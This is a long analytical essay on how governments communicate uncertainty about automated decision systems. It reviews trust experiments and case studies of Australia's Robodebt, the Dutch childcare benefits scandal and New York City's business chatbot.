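People may see a government agency's admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, because they expect a capable agency to know how well its own system works. Or they may see it as a sign of honesty, and be less shocked when mistakes come to light later. The same person can have both reactions. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, quote earlier research by Johnson and Slovic, who found that admissions of uncertainty gave a general sense of honesty, but not enough to offset doubts about an agency's competence.

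### Ranges and vague words

Van der Bles and her co-authors tested the predictions on official statistics, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and, instead of a range, a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

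On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no admission of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study, which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read a vague sentence like the one in the earlier experiments.

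The table gives both studies' results in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of people who saw no admission of uncertainty trusted the number more than the average person who saw one. The share is 56% for a drop of 0.15 and would be 50% if there were no effect.

| Change in trust, compared with no admission | Range | Vague words |
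|---|---|---|
| In the number, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| In the number, Kerr and colleagues | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| In the source, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| In the source, Kerr and colleagues | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.09 |

Stating uncertainty as a range slightly lowers trust in the number and barely affects trust in whoever published it. Vague words lower both more, perhaps because they leave readers to imagine how large the uncertainty is. In a follow-up with 2,309 people in Britain, Kerr's team compared estimates of current COVID-19 deaths with forecasts for the coming week. Vague words again lowered trust in the number, but neither vague words nor a range affected trust in the source. Whether the number described the present or the future made no difference, which is mildly encouraging for agencies whose systems make predictions.

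Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either of these studies, but it has in some other research. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes an experiment in which readers trusted scientists more when news stories attributed the caveats to the scientists themselves. In another, trust rose when outside researchers raised the caveats. Open conflict between experts tends to reduce trust, so an agency and its auditor may lose more trust by disputing an error rate in public than by jointly publishing a wide range.

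The wording of an admission also affects whether people notice it. When van der Bles and her co-authors wrote that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000", readers' trust didn't drop, but they didn't see the number as any less certain. Giving a range of 17,000 to 215,000 beside the central figure made readers aware of the uncertainty without significantly lowering their trust. Giving the same range without the central figure, or writing it as "±99,000", lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation.

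In one experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed readers' trust. People may not know whether a range is wide for that kind of figure, so an agency should explain what its range means in practice, for example that between 6 and 11 of every 100 people in the claimant's position are affected.

In the BBC experiment, readers of a real article in October 2019 saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but it didn't affect their trust in the number or in the statisticians. This was an easier test, however, because the range was narrow and the readers already thought highly of the statisticians.

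*Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports experiments on Britain's economic growth figures with more than 3,000 people in 2018 and more than 4,000 in 2020, when the economy had just shrunk by a fifth. Most participants assumed the figures were uncertain even when nobody had told them so, but many badly misjudged how uncertain they were. Giving participants numerical information about the uncertainty brought their estimates closer to the size of past revisions, without lowering trust in the statistical office.

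Agencies that have measured their errors can apply these findings by publishing a range. Many haven't measured them, and none of these experiments tested the statement "we have not measured this". Such an agency can still be specific by stating the limits its data allow, even if they are as wide as 2% to 82%. Few people would find that range reassuring, but it is more informative than "our system may sometimes make mistakes".

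### When bad news follows

All of these experiments measured trust straight after the admission, before anything had gone wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) went further, in an experiment with 328 British adults in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative said it was 60% effective and had a very good chance of working for them. In the other, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate.

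The two groups trusted the representative about equally until they read that the most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the confident announcement, which ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower in trust than the other group.

The new figure of 40% was below the candid representative's range of 50% to 70%, so that range had been too optimistic as well. People still seem to have given the representative some credit for the warning itself. But the candid announcement also gave a reason for the uncertainty and used more cautious language throughout, so the experiment can't show which part helped. The experiment was too small to rule out an initial drop in trust of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

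*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* reports a larger experiment that Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran that December with 2,165 British adults. The researchers asked participants whether they would take a vaccine and how safe or effective they thought it was, but didn't measure trust in the government. One group read that a vaccine was 90% effective. Another also saw a range of 83% to 97%, and a third saw the range with an explanation. Other participants read similar messages about serious side effects, which the manufacturer estimated at 2 in 10,000, with a range of 1 to 6.

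The ranges didn't reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated. The only negative effect was a small drop in perceived safety, 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, among people who saw a range for side effects with an explanation. The explanation included the possibility that more side effects might appear later, which gave people a new reason for concern in addition to the range.

The researchers then told participants that the vaccine had turned out to be 83% effective, or that 6 in 10,000 people had serious side effects. Of the people who had seen only the 90% figure, 80% said the vaccine was a little less effective than they had expected, compared with 59% of those who had also seen the plain range. Those who had seen a range were also more willing to take the vaccine after the disappointing news. The difference was similar for side effects but not quite significant. Seeing the range did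 little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness.

These experiments give some support to the idea that candour softens later disappointment. But in both, the bad news arrived in the same survey as the admission of uncertainty. An agency's bad news may come a year after its admission, when most people have forgotten the admission or never read it. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, the Canadian government researchers Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) advise communicators to consider long-term effects separately from short-term ones. They also suggest emphasising the positive side of uncertainty where possible, such as a growing body of evidence. An agency can do that only if it is gathering evidence that will reduce the uncertainty.

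### Sceptics and supporters

Small average effects can hide larger, opposite effects that cancel out. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 601 Americans said how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then read either that the vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they weren't. For half of them, the text added that the evidence was uncertain and explained why. The second experiment did the same with 1,001 people and the question of whether hurricanes had become more frequent.

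On average the caveat made little difference to trust. But it lowered trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and raised it among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicted. In the hurricane experiment, people's prior beliefs barely affected their trust once they had read the caveat. Van der Bles and her co-authors hadn't found this pattern when they looked at attitudes to immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the texts in that study may not have been controversial enough.

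In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues compared a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines, taken from the website of Britain's National Health Service, with a balanced version they wrote, which added risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. On average, people trusted the two versions about equally, but people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced one more. Only the 14% or so who were most enthusiastic about the vaccines found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy.

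The largest group in the OECD's survey had no confidence in government AI on any point. A claim that a system works well contradicts what these people expect, so an honest account of its errors might gain some of their trust. It might also lower trust somewhat among people who are keen on AI. Nobody seems to have tested this with a government system.

Candour can mean less public support for a policy even when it doesn't reduce trust. In a second experiment, on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one, but readers of the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly. A minister who wants support for a new fraud model may therefore have a reason to avoid a balanced account, even if it would increase trust in the department.

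### What people think of faulty government AI

The most relevant experiment on government AI produced much larger effects. Wuttke and colleagues asked 1,198 people in Britain to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each task, each person read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. In one, officials did the work, often slowly and with mistakes. In another, AI did it faster, more cheaply or more consistently. The other three described the same benefits but added a serious fault.

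After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people could trust the government to act in citizens' interests and to make quick and good decisions. They also rated how strongly they felt that people were losing control over government decisions.

| Description | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI brings benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
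| Benefits, but the government can't go back | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but people can't effectively challenge decisions | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody knows how the AI decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but also made people feel less in control. Reading about any one fault then more than cancelled that gain, leaving trust in AI about half a point below trust in slow, fallible officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a fault wanted the state to use less AI.

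The experiment didn't test how people respond when an agency admits uncertainty, so it doesn't show that governments should keep quiet about what they don't know. In the welfare version about not knowing how the AI decides, the supplier refuses to disclose its rules, critics suspect bias against single parents and minorities, and applicants receive generic rejection letters. In the version about challenging decisions, overworked officials approve most of the AI's decisions without a meaningful review, and the AI also handles the first appeal. Neither version describes anyone admitting or measuring a problem, or offering a remedy.

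The results show that people object to such systems once they learn about them, but not how people would react if an agency said, "We can't fully explain this model, so we check 500 of its decisions every month, and no payment stops until an official has heard from you." That agency would be running a different system as well as communicating differently.

The effects were also smaller for welfare alone, where not knowing how the AI decides lowered trust by 0.40 points compared with officials doing the work. The drops for the other two faults, 0.24 and 0.20, could have been due to chance. The welfare story about officials described inconsistent decisions and waits of four to six weeks, so people may have judged the faulty AI against a poor alternative.

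### Disclosing AI use and seeing its mistakes

Simply admitting to using AI can lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, apparently because using it seemed less legitimate. Experiments on news found similar drops in trust, while results in advertising were mixed. In focus groups, people asked for more information about substantial uses of AI than a label alone provides.

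A government agency may have a legal duty to disclose its use of AI, so the more useful question is what else to say. General reassurance doesn't seem to help much. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an online experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government AI projects. People's existing trust in government and their privacy concerns mattered more.

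Seeing a system fail may affect people more than reading that it can fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In a 2017 study by Rossi and colleagues, people lost more trust in a household robot after severe mistakes than after trivial ones. Timing also matters, since Desai and colleagues found in 2013 that people lost trust in a robot when it became unreliable early on, although a questionnaire at the end did not capture this loss.

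These studies involved forecasts and robots, so an agency can learn little from the sizes of their effects. But they suggest that a single satisfaction survey could easily miss the damage from a bad launch. They also suggest that an average error rate is an incomplete warning, because it counts mistakenly requesting a document the same as wrongly stopping someone's income, though people probably weigh these errors differently.

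### When lower trust is the right response

Suppose people assume that an agency's program gets 2% of cases wrong, and the agency then reports that the true figure is 8%. They would be right to trust its decisions less, because they were too confident before. But they would be wrong to conclude that the agency is worse than a neighbouring one that has never measured its errors, since the neighbour might be getting 15% of its cases wrong.

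Van der Bles and colleagues consider it reasonable for people to trust a number somewhat less after learning that it is uncertain. Losing trust in the statisticians for admitting the uncertainty is harder to justify. An experiment that compares an admission with silence will record both reactions as lower trust, so it helps to ask separately about the number and its source. Vague admissions fall in between, because a source that knows the range of uncertainty and withholds it deserves some of the distrust it gets.

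In Wuttke's stories, much of the loss of trust was warranted. A government that can't explain its refusals, and sends appeals back to the same software, should lose trust when people find out. An independent appeal would fix that, but better wording wouldn't. The half-point rise in trust after people read about AI's benefits isn't clearly warranted, because they read claims that the AI was fast and consistent but saw no evidence of how often it was wrong.

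O'Neill's objection to maximising trust also applies to how governments describe their AI systems. The description that produced the most trust in Wuttke's experiment mentioned the benefits and left out the faults. A description like that would mislead people about a bad system. A better test of a description is whether people trust a good system more than a bad one after reading about each.

### Decisions about oneself

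Agencies should be cautious about applying the findings on statistics to letters about individual decisions. A range around an unemployment figure shows only how precise the figure is. An agency that writes "8% of these decisions are wrong, and the true figure could be between 6% and 11%" admits both that it makes mistakes and that it doesn't know exactly how many. The experiments on ranges tested only the second admission, and the first is probably the one that worries claimants.

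A reader of the BBC website is not personally affected by whether the unemployment rate is 4.1% or 3.9%, but someone whose housing support is about to stop may be one of the 8% whose cases the system gets wrong. That person might see the error rate as proof that the agency is careless with people's lives, or be relieved to learn that the mistake is known and can be corrected. Someone whose claim succeeded may hardly notice the figure.

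Statisticians usually gain nothing if people believe a particular unemployment figure, whereas an agency that refuses a claim benefits if the claimant accepts the refusal. The agency's admission of uncertainty could therefore seem more honest than a statistician's, because it goes against the agency's interest. But it could also seem like an excuse prepared in advance, particularly if the agency stops the payment anyway.

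Finally, the vaccine experiments measured whether people would choose to take a vaccine. A claimant has no such choice, so it is most useful to measure whether they challenge a wrong decision. If lower trust leads someone to check their bank statement and appeal, they might get their money back.

### An experiment that would settle it

An agency could test whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust by randomly assigning claimants to receive one of four versions of its letter: the current letter, the current letter with a vague admission of uncertainty, one with an error rate and its range, and one with the same range plus an account of how the agency catches mistakes and what the claimant can do. Every version would have to be true, and everyone would keep the same rights and safeguards, so only the wording would differ. The test should include both successful and unsuccessful claimants.

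To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two versions, the agency would need about 700 survey replies for each of the four versions, or 2,800 in total. To test whether one version's effect differs by that amount between successful and unsuccessful claimants, it would need about 5,600 replies for a single pair of versions. A large benefits agency could collect that many, but a small council could not and might have to join with others.

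The agency should ask people separately about their trust in the decision and their trust in the agency, a week after the letter and again six months later. By the second survey, some people will have learned that their decision was wrong, so the agency can see whether admitting uncertainty earlier reduced their loss of trust. If possible, it should run the same test on a second system with a different error rate. If people trust both systems equally after reading that one is wrong 2% of the time and the other 20%, the letters haven't helped them judge how much to trust each system.

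The agency could test the effect of a safeguard, such as waiting for the claimant's reply before stopping a payment, by introducing it in randomly chosen offices first. Offices with and without the safeguard would then each send some claimants the plain letter and others the letter with the range. This would show whether people accept an admission of uncertainty more readily when the agency has acted on the problem, which Wuttke's experiment couldn't show.

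People who distrust the agency may throw the survey away, so the agency should also count appeals, which it records for everyone. Experienced officials who don't know which letter each claimant received would recheck a random sample of decisions to find which were wrong. Suppose that with the current letter, 10% of people with wrong decisions appeal, and 5% of people with correct ones do. If the letter with the range raises the appeal rate for wrong decisions to 30% and leaves the rate for correct ones at 5%, it has helped people distrust decisions that were wrong, even if average trust in the agency has fallen.

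## What overclaiming costs governments, and why they do it

Overclaiming means stating more about a system's accuracy, fairness, savings or legality than the evidence supports. Governments tend to announce new systems with a single figure, or with a promise and no figure, even though giving a range barely reduced trust in the publisher in the experiments on official statistics. Some overclaiming is lying, but it can also happen when several people each have an understandable reason to leave out a doubt.

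### Credit now, blame later

A minister can claim a fraud system's expected savings when announcing it, before it has handled a single case. Errors take longer to appear, and by then the minister may have another job. Scott Morrison approved work on Robodebt as Australia's social services minister in February 2015 and left the post that September. Christian Porter was the minister when complaints surged at the end of 2016.

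The political scientist David Mayhew described "credit claiming" in 1974 as politicians' efforts to convince voters that they personally caused something good. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One strategy he listed was to keep spending on a failing policy, since stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Software is well suited to another strategy, which Christopher Hood described in *The Blame Game* (2011), in which officials can protect themselves by following a fixed procedure instead of using their own judgment.

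Overclaiming and admitting doubt both attract blame, but admitting doubt attracts it sooner, so Weaver's argument doesn't necessarily predict cautious promises. If a minister says that a model gets 8% of cases wrong, an opposition politician can ask that afternoon why the government is using it. Without that admission, the question may come years later, when somebody else has to answer it.

Suppliers have similar incentives to overclaim. A bidder who offers a range of likely savings can lose the contract to one who confidently offers a single figure, and after the sale the agency, more than the supplier, has to answer for mistakes. *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (2025), a conceptual paper, lists "false illusions of certainty" among the dangers of using AI to support political decisions.

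### Why budgets contain one number

The economist Charles Manski uses "incredible certitude" to mean certainty that the evidence doesn't support. *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2019) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws. In 2010 it helped to predict that the Obamacare health reform would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond. A former director told Manski that Congress would be very displeased if the office reported uncertainty, so impartial analysts can feel much the same pressure as ministers.

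Manski's earlier paper, *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), sorts such practices into types. One is wishful extrapolation, which means extending a result to new cases on assumptions that don't hold. An agency does this if it investigates its most suspicious files and assumes the rest will yield debts at the same rate. Analysts can also replace the quantity that matters with one they can state exactly. For example, an agency might report how many records in two databases disagree, when the public needs to know how many people the agency overpaid.

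Manski considers several possible defences of false certainty. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but psychological research shows only that people differ widely in how they handle it. Another is that everyone needs to work from the same figure. Manski accepts that a budget has to contain a number, but sees no reason why analysts can't publish a low and a high estimate beside it.

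The remaining defence is that treating a forecast as true makes decisions simpler. Manski shows that this can be reasonable in some cases. Suppose an agency rates outcomes from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that its forecast is right. If the forecast is right, the best option is worth a and the next best is worth b. If it is wrong, the agency's choice might be worth 0 and an alternative 1. The most that a fuller analysis could gain is therefore:

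maximum gain = p × b + (1 − p) − p × a

If p is 0.9, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, the result is negative, so more analysis can't help. If p is 0.5, the possible gain is 0.4, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. An agency can safely ignore uncertainty here only if it already has good reason to be nearly certain.

As Manski points out, an agency that treats its forecast as true also has no reason to learn more. It will see no need for a pilot or a random comparison group, so it may never find out that the forecast was wrong.

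### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is unusually well documented because a royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, investigated it and published a *Report* (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the report's overview.

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings themselves, while the tax office held yearly totals from employers. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the two, and its staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

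Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years and removed most of the staff from the process. The department told people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, a program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. Mia, an invented recipient, works from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that tax year.

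| Per fortnight, January to June | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Mia owes nothing, but her apparent debt over 13 fortnights is $5,850, or $6,435 if the scheme adds a 10% penalty. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

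To clear herself, Mia might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had contacted the department, so it could expect to use averaging on most of the rest. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

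### What officials knew and what they claimed

The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law that Human Services applied. In late 2014, Social Services lawyers warned that entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, a draft of the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. The proposal didn't mention averaging and, the Royal Commission found, falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

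The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. That extrapolation was too optimistic, because staff had already reviewed the files most likely to contain large debts, and a mismatch in income records doesn't necessarily mean someone was overpaid.

In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the pilots. By January the news was full of reports of false debts. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers instead insisted that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system hadn't changed. The commission criticised the human services minister, Alan Tudge, for using the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reported. The commission also said Porter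 should at least have asked to see any legal advice on the scheme.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Social Services obtained new in-house advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but the advice cited no statute or court case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 warning but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the plan. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available, and ministers used that report to answer critics. Officials had misled the Ombudsman and gained an endorsement that was more persuasive than their own assurances.

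Tribunal members set aside debts because income averaging couldn't prove what anyone had earned. Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had it finalised. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, after two recipients went to court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt.

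Robodebt used fixed rules, not opaque AI, and anyone who knew the method could have reproduced Mia's debt with a calculator and seen the mistake. Her debt notice didn't explain the method, but officials could have explained it in a paragraph. They could also have resolved the uncertainty about her earnings by asking her employer, as staff used to do. If a learned model had produced the debts, critics would probably have taken longer to find the error, and ministers would have had the same reasons to deny it.

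### Refunds, settlements and penalties

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. A class action settlement paid group members about $112 million in 2022. Their lawyers later appealed, seeking compensation for misconduct that had since come to light, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. That works out to an average of $3,800 each.

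Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost $971 million to run and wind up, for a net loss of $565 million. The new settlement raises that loss to more than $1 billion. The scheme was meant to provide most of the package's $1.7 billion in savings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions from its investigation and the other evidence was insufficient. A separate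 disciplinary process for public servants ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals.

### Australian law in late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. Agencies would have to tell people about automation in plain language, give them a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules. The independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

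The Australian government held a public consultation on automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025) and was still consulting in September 2026. That month Kate Chaney introduced a bill to require risk assessments, explanations and human accountability. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

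The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, now advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. That should make Robodebt's legal fault harder to repeat, though Parliament can still authorise an inaccurate system.

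Newer systems have raised similar concerns. Since November 2025 a program has determined how much funding older Australians get for care, and assessors couldn't override it. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Chaney said a later fix covered only "clearly incorrect" results. Santow and Sacher (2026) objected that a disability support bill would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards.

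The employment department confirmed in October 2026 that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system and failures to apply the law properly. The department said the necessary changes were being put in place, but advocates replied that the government hadn't shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. An independent check of a random sample of penalties would be better evidence than either statement.

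### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

By early estimates, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and it demanded repayments that often reached tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials checking a selected application couldn't see why the model had given it a high score.

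But the model was only one way families came under suspicion. When investigators suspected a childcare agency, they also pursued all its clients, assuming that 80% were fraudulent and 20% innocent. They had no figures to support this. In 2014 they classed 317 clients of an agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, although inspections had found no evidence of fraud. Almost all of the 317 had dual nationality.

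The tax authority also held that the law required parents to repay everything over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that officials could consider whether a repayment was proportionate. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned that it was acting wrongly, but it didn't change its policy. A better risk model would therefore have spared some families an investigation, but those found to have made a small mistake would still have faced ruinous repayments.

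The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party then won the most seats, and he led the next government, formed by the same four parties. Trust in Dutch politics rose early in the pandemic and fell in 2021, but the scandal coincided with lockdowns and record-long coalition talks, so it is hard to say how much it reduced public trust. Comparing the accused parents with similar families would help separate these causes, but it would miss any loss of trust among people who only read about the scandal.

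### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's technology, to help business owners with the city's rules. The city presented it as a source of trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to the chatbot's answers, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The reporters chose the questions, so their examples don't show how often the chatbot was wrong.

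The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that the city should fix such technology instead of abandoning it. That can be a fair argument for a trial with willing testers, but the people asking about tips and tenants were running real businesses. The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said the city would close it to save money.

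### Does a disclaimer admit uncertainty?

The chatbot carried a warning that it might produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. After the reports, the city strengthened the warning and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. This made the city's literal claims more accurate. Telephone helpline staff also make mistakes, and callers usually get no warning. A careful user of the chatbot might have checked the linked web pages.

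But the disclaimer applied equally to every answer, so users could only be cautious in general. A landlord couldn't learn from it whether the chatbot was wrong once in 1,000 answers or once in five, or whether housing was one of its weak subjects. Vague admissions like this one lowered trust most in the experiments.

The disclaimer also relied on users to spot wrong answers, which they couldn't easily do. A shop owner who could recognise a wrong answer about the law on cash would have little need for the chatbot. The city had lawyers who knew the correct answers and could have tested the chatbot on them before launch. Hood calls it "individualisation" when an organisation avoids blame by leaving people to manage a risk themselves, and the disclaimer did much the same.

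The people most exposed to the errors often weren't the users. If the chatbot wrongly told a restaurant owner he could keep part of the waiters' tips, the waiters lost money without ever having seen the warning.

Officials defended Robodebt in a similar way, arguing that averaging was acceptable because people had a chance to correct the figures first. This left recipients to make up for the department's lack of evidence, but some never received the letter and others couldn't obtain old payslips.

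A disclaimer acknowledges uncertainty properly if the agency says what it has tested, what it found and what it will do when the system is wrong. A warning that leaves other people to bear all the consequences of errors mainly protects the agency. New York could have written (with invented numbers here), "Our lawyers checked 500 answers in September and found 60 wrong, mostly about housing and wages, so the chatbot no longer answers questions on those subjects. If you relied on one of its answers, we will take that into account before fining you." This would have committed the city to bearing some of the consequences of its own errors.

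### Overclaims that nobody punishes

A cynical minister could conclude from these cases that overclaiming is fairly safe. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and won the 2019 election while Robodebt was still running. Rutte returned to office after the Dutch scandal. No minister has lost their job over DWP's advances model, which directly saved less than £5 million over three years.

The famous scandals also make overclaiming look riskier for ministers than it is. Suppose ministers overclaim about 40 systems, outsiders expose four of them, and one minister resigns. The risk of losing office is 25% among the exposed cases but 2.5% among all 40. Exposure is more likely when a system takes money from many people who can find lawyers and journalists than when it quietly fails to identify people who need help.

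To correct this, a researcher could list every automated system in a government's budget papers for one year, record what ministers promised, and check each promise five years later. This would show how common overclaims are and how many go unpunished, which collecting more scandals cannot do. Until someone does it, the claim that overclaiming usually backfires on politicians is a guess, and the evidence here suggests that it usually doesn't.

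Overclaiming harms agencies more reliably than it harms ministers. Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary staff for Robodebt because the online system that was supposed to replace staff didn't work. The department's successor is still dealing with the settlement in 2026. Staff also stop warning managers about problems if they learn that managers ignore their warnings.

Later projects suffer too, sometimes unfairly, because a well-tested system may meet suspicion caused by an earlier failure. Automated decisions have become one of Australia's most politically sensitive AI topics, partly because of Robodebt, according to iTnews. Agencies still automate decisions, but they may respond to the suspicion by not disclosing that they do. When the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did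 so.

Overclaiming does the most harm to people who had no part in it. Some Robodebt recipients paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove otherwise, and while the scheme was still expanding, reports linked it to suicides. Compensation can cover some of the financial loss, but it comes late. Anyone who received a false debt in 2016 and wants an individual assessment under the new settlement can't expect payment before mid-2028.

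## Justifying use, limiting it or refusing it when knowledge is incomplete

An agency that describes its system honestly still has to decide whether to use it. If it waited for complete knowledge, it would never start, and officials would keep making their own mistakes. There are serious arguments for refusing some predictive systems altogether, for judging them only against the officials they would replace, and for using them once the agency has limited the harm they can do.

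### The case for refusing some predictions

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue for refusing to use machine learning that predicts a person's future and then determines how an institution treats that person. They studied eight prominent examples, including tools that predict whether someone will reoffend, drop out of university or repay a loan. They found the same flaws in all eight, including a gap between the recorded outcome and what the institution cared about, errors that fell unequally on different groups, and little chance for people to contest the result. They conclude that redesign doesn't easily remove these flaws, so developers should have to show that such a tool is justified before anyone uses it.

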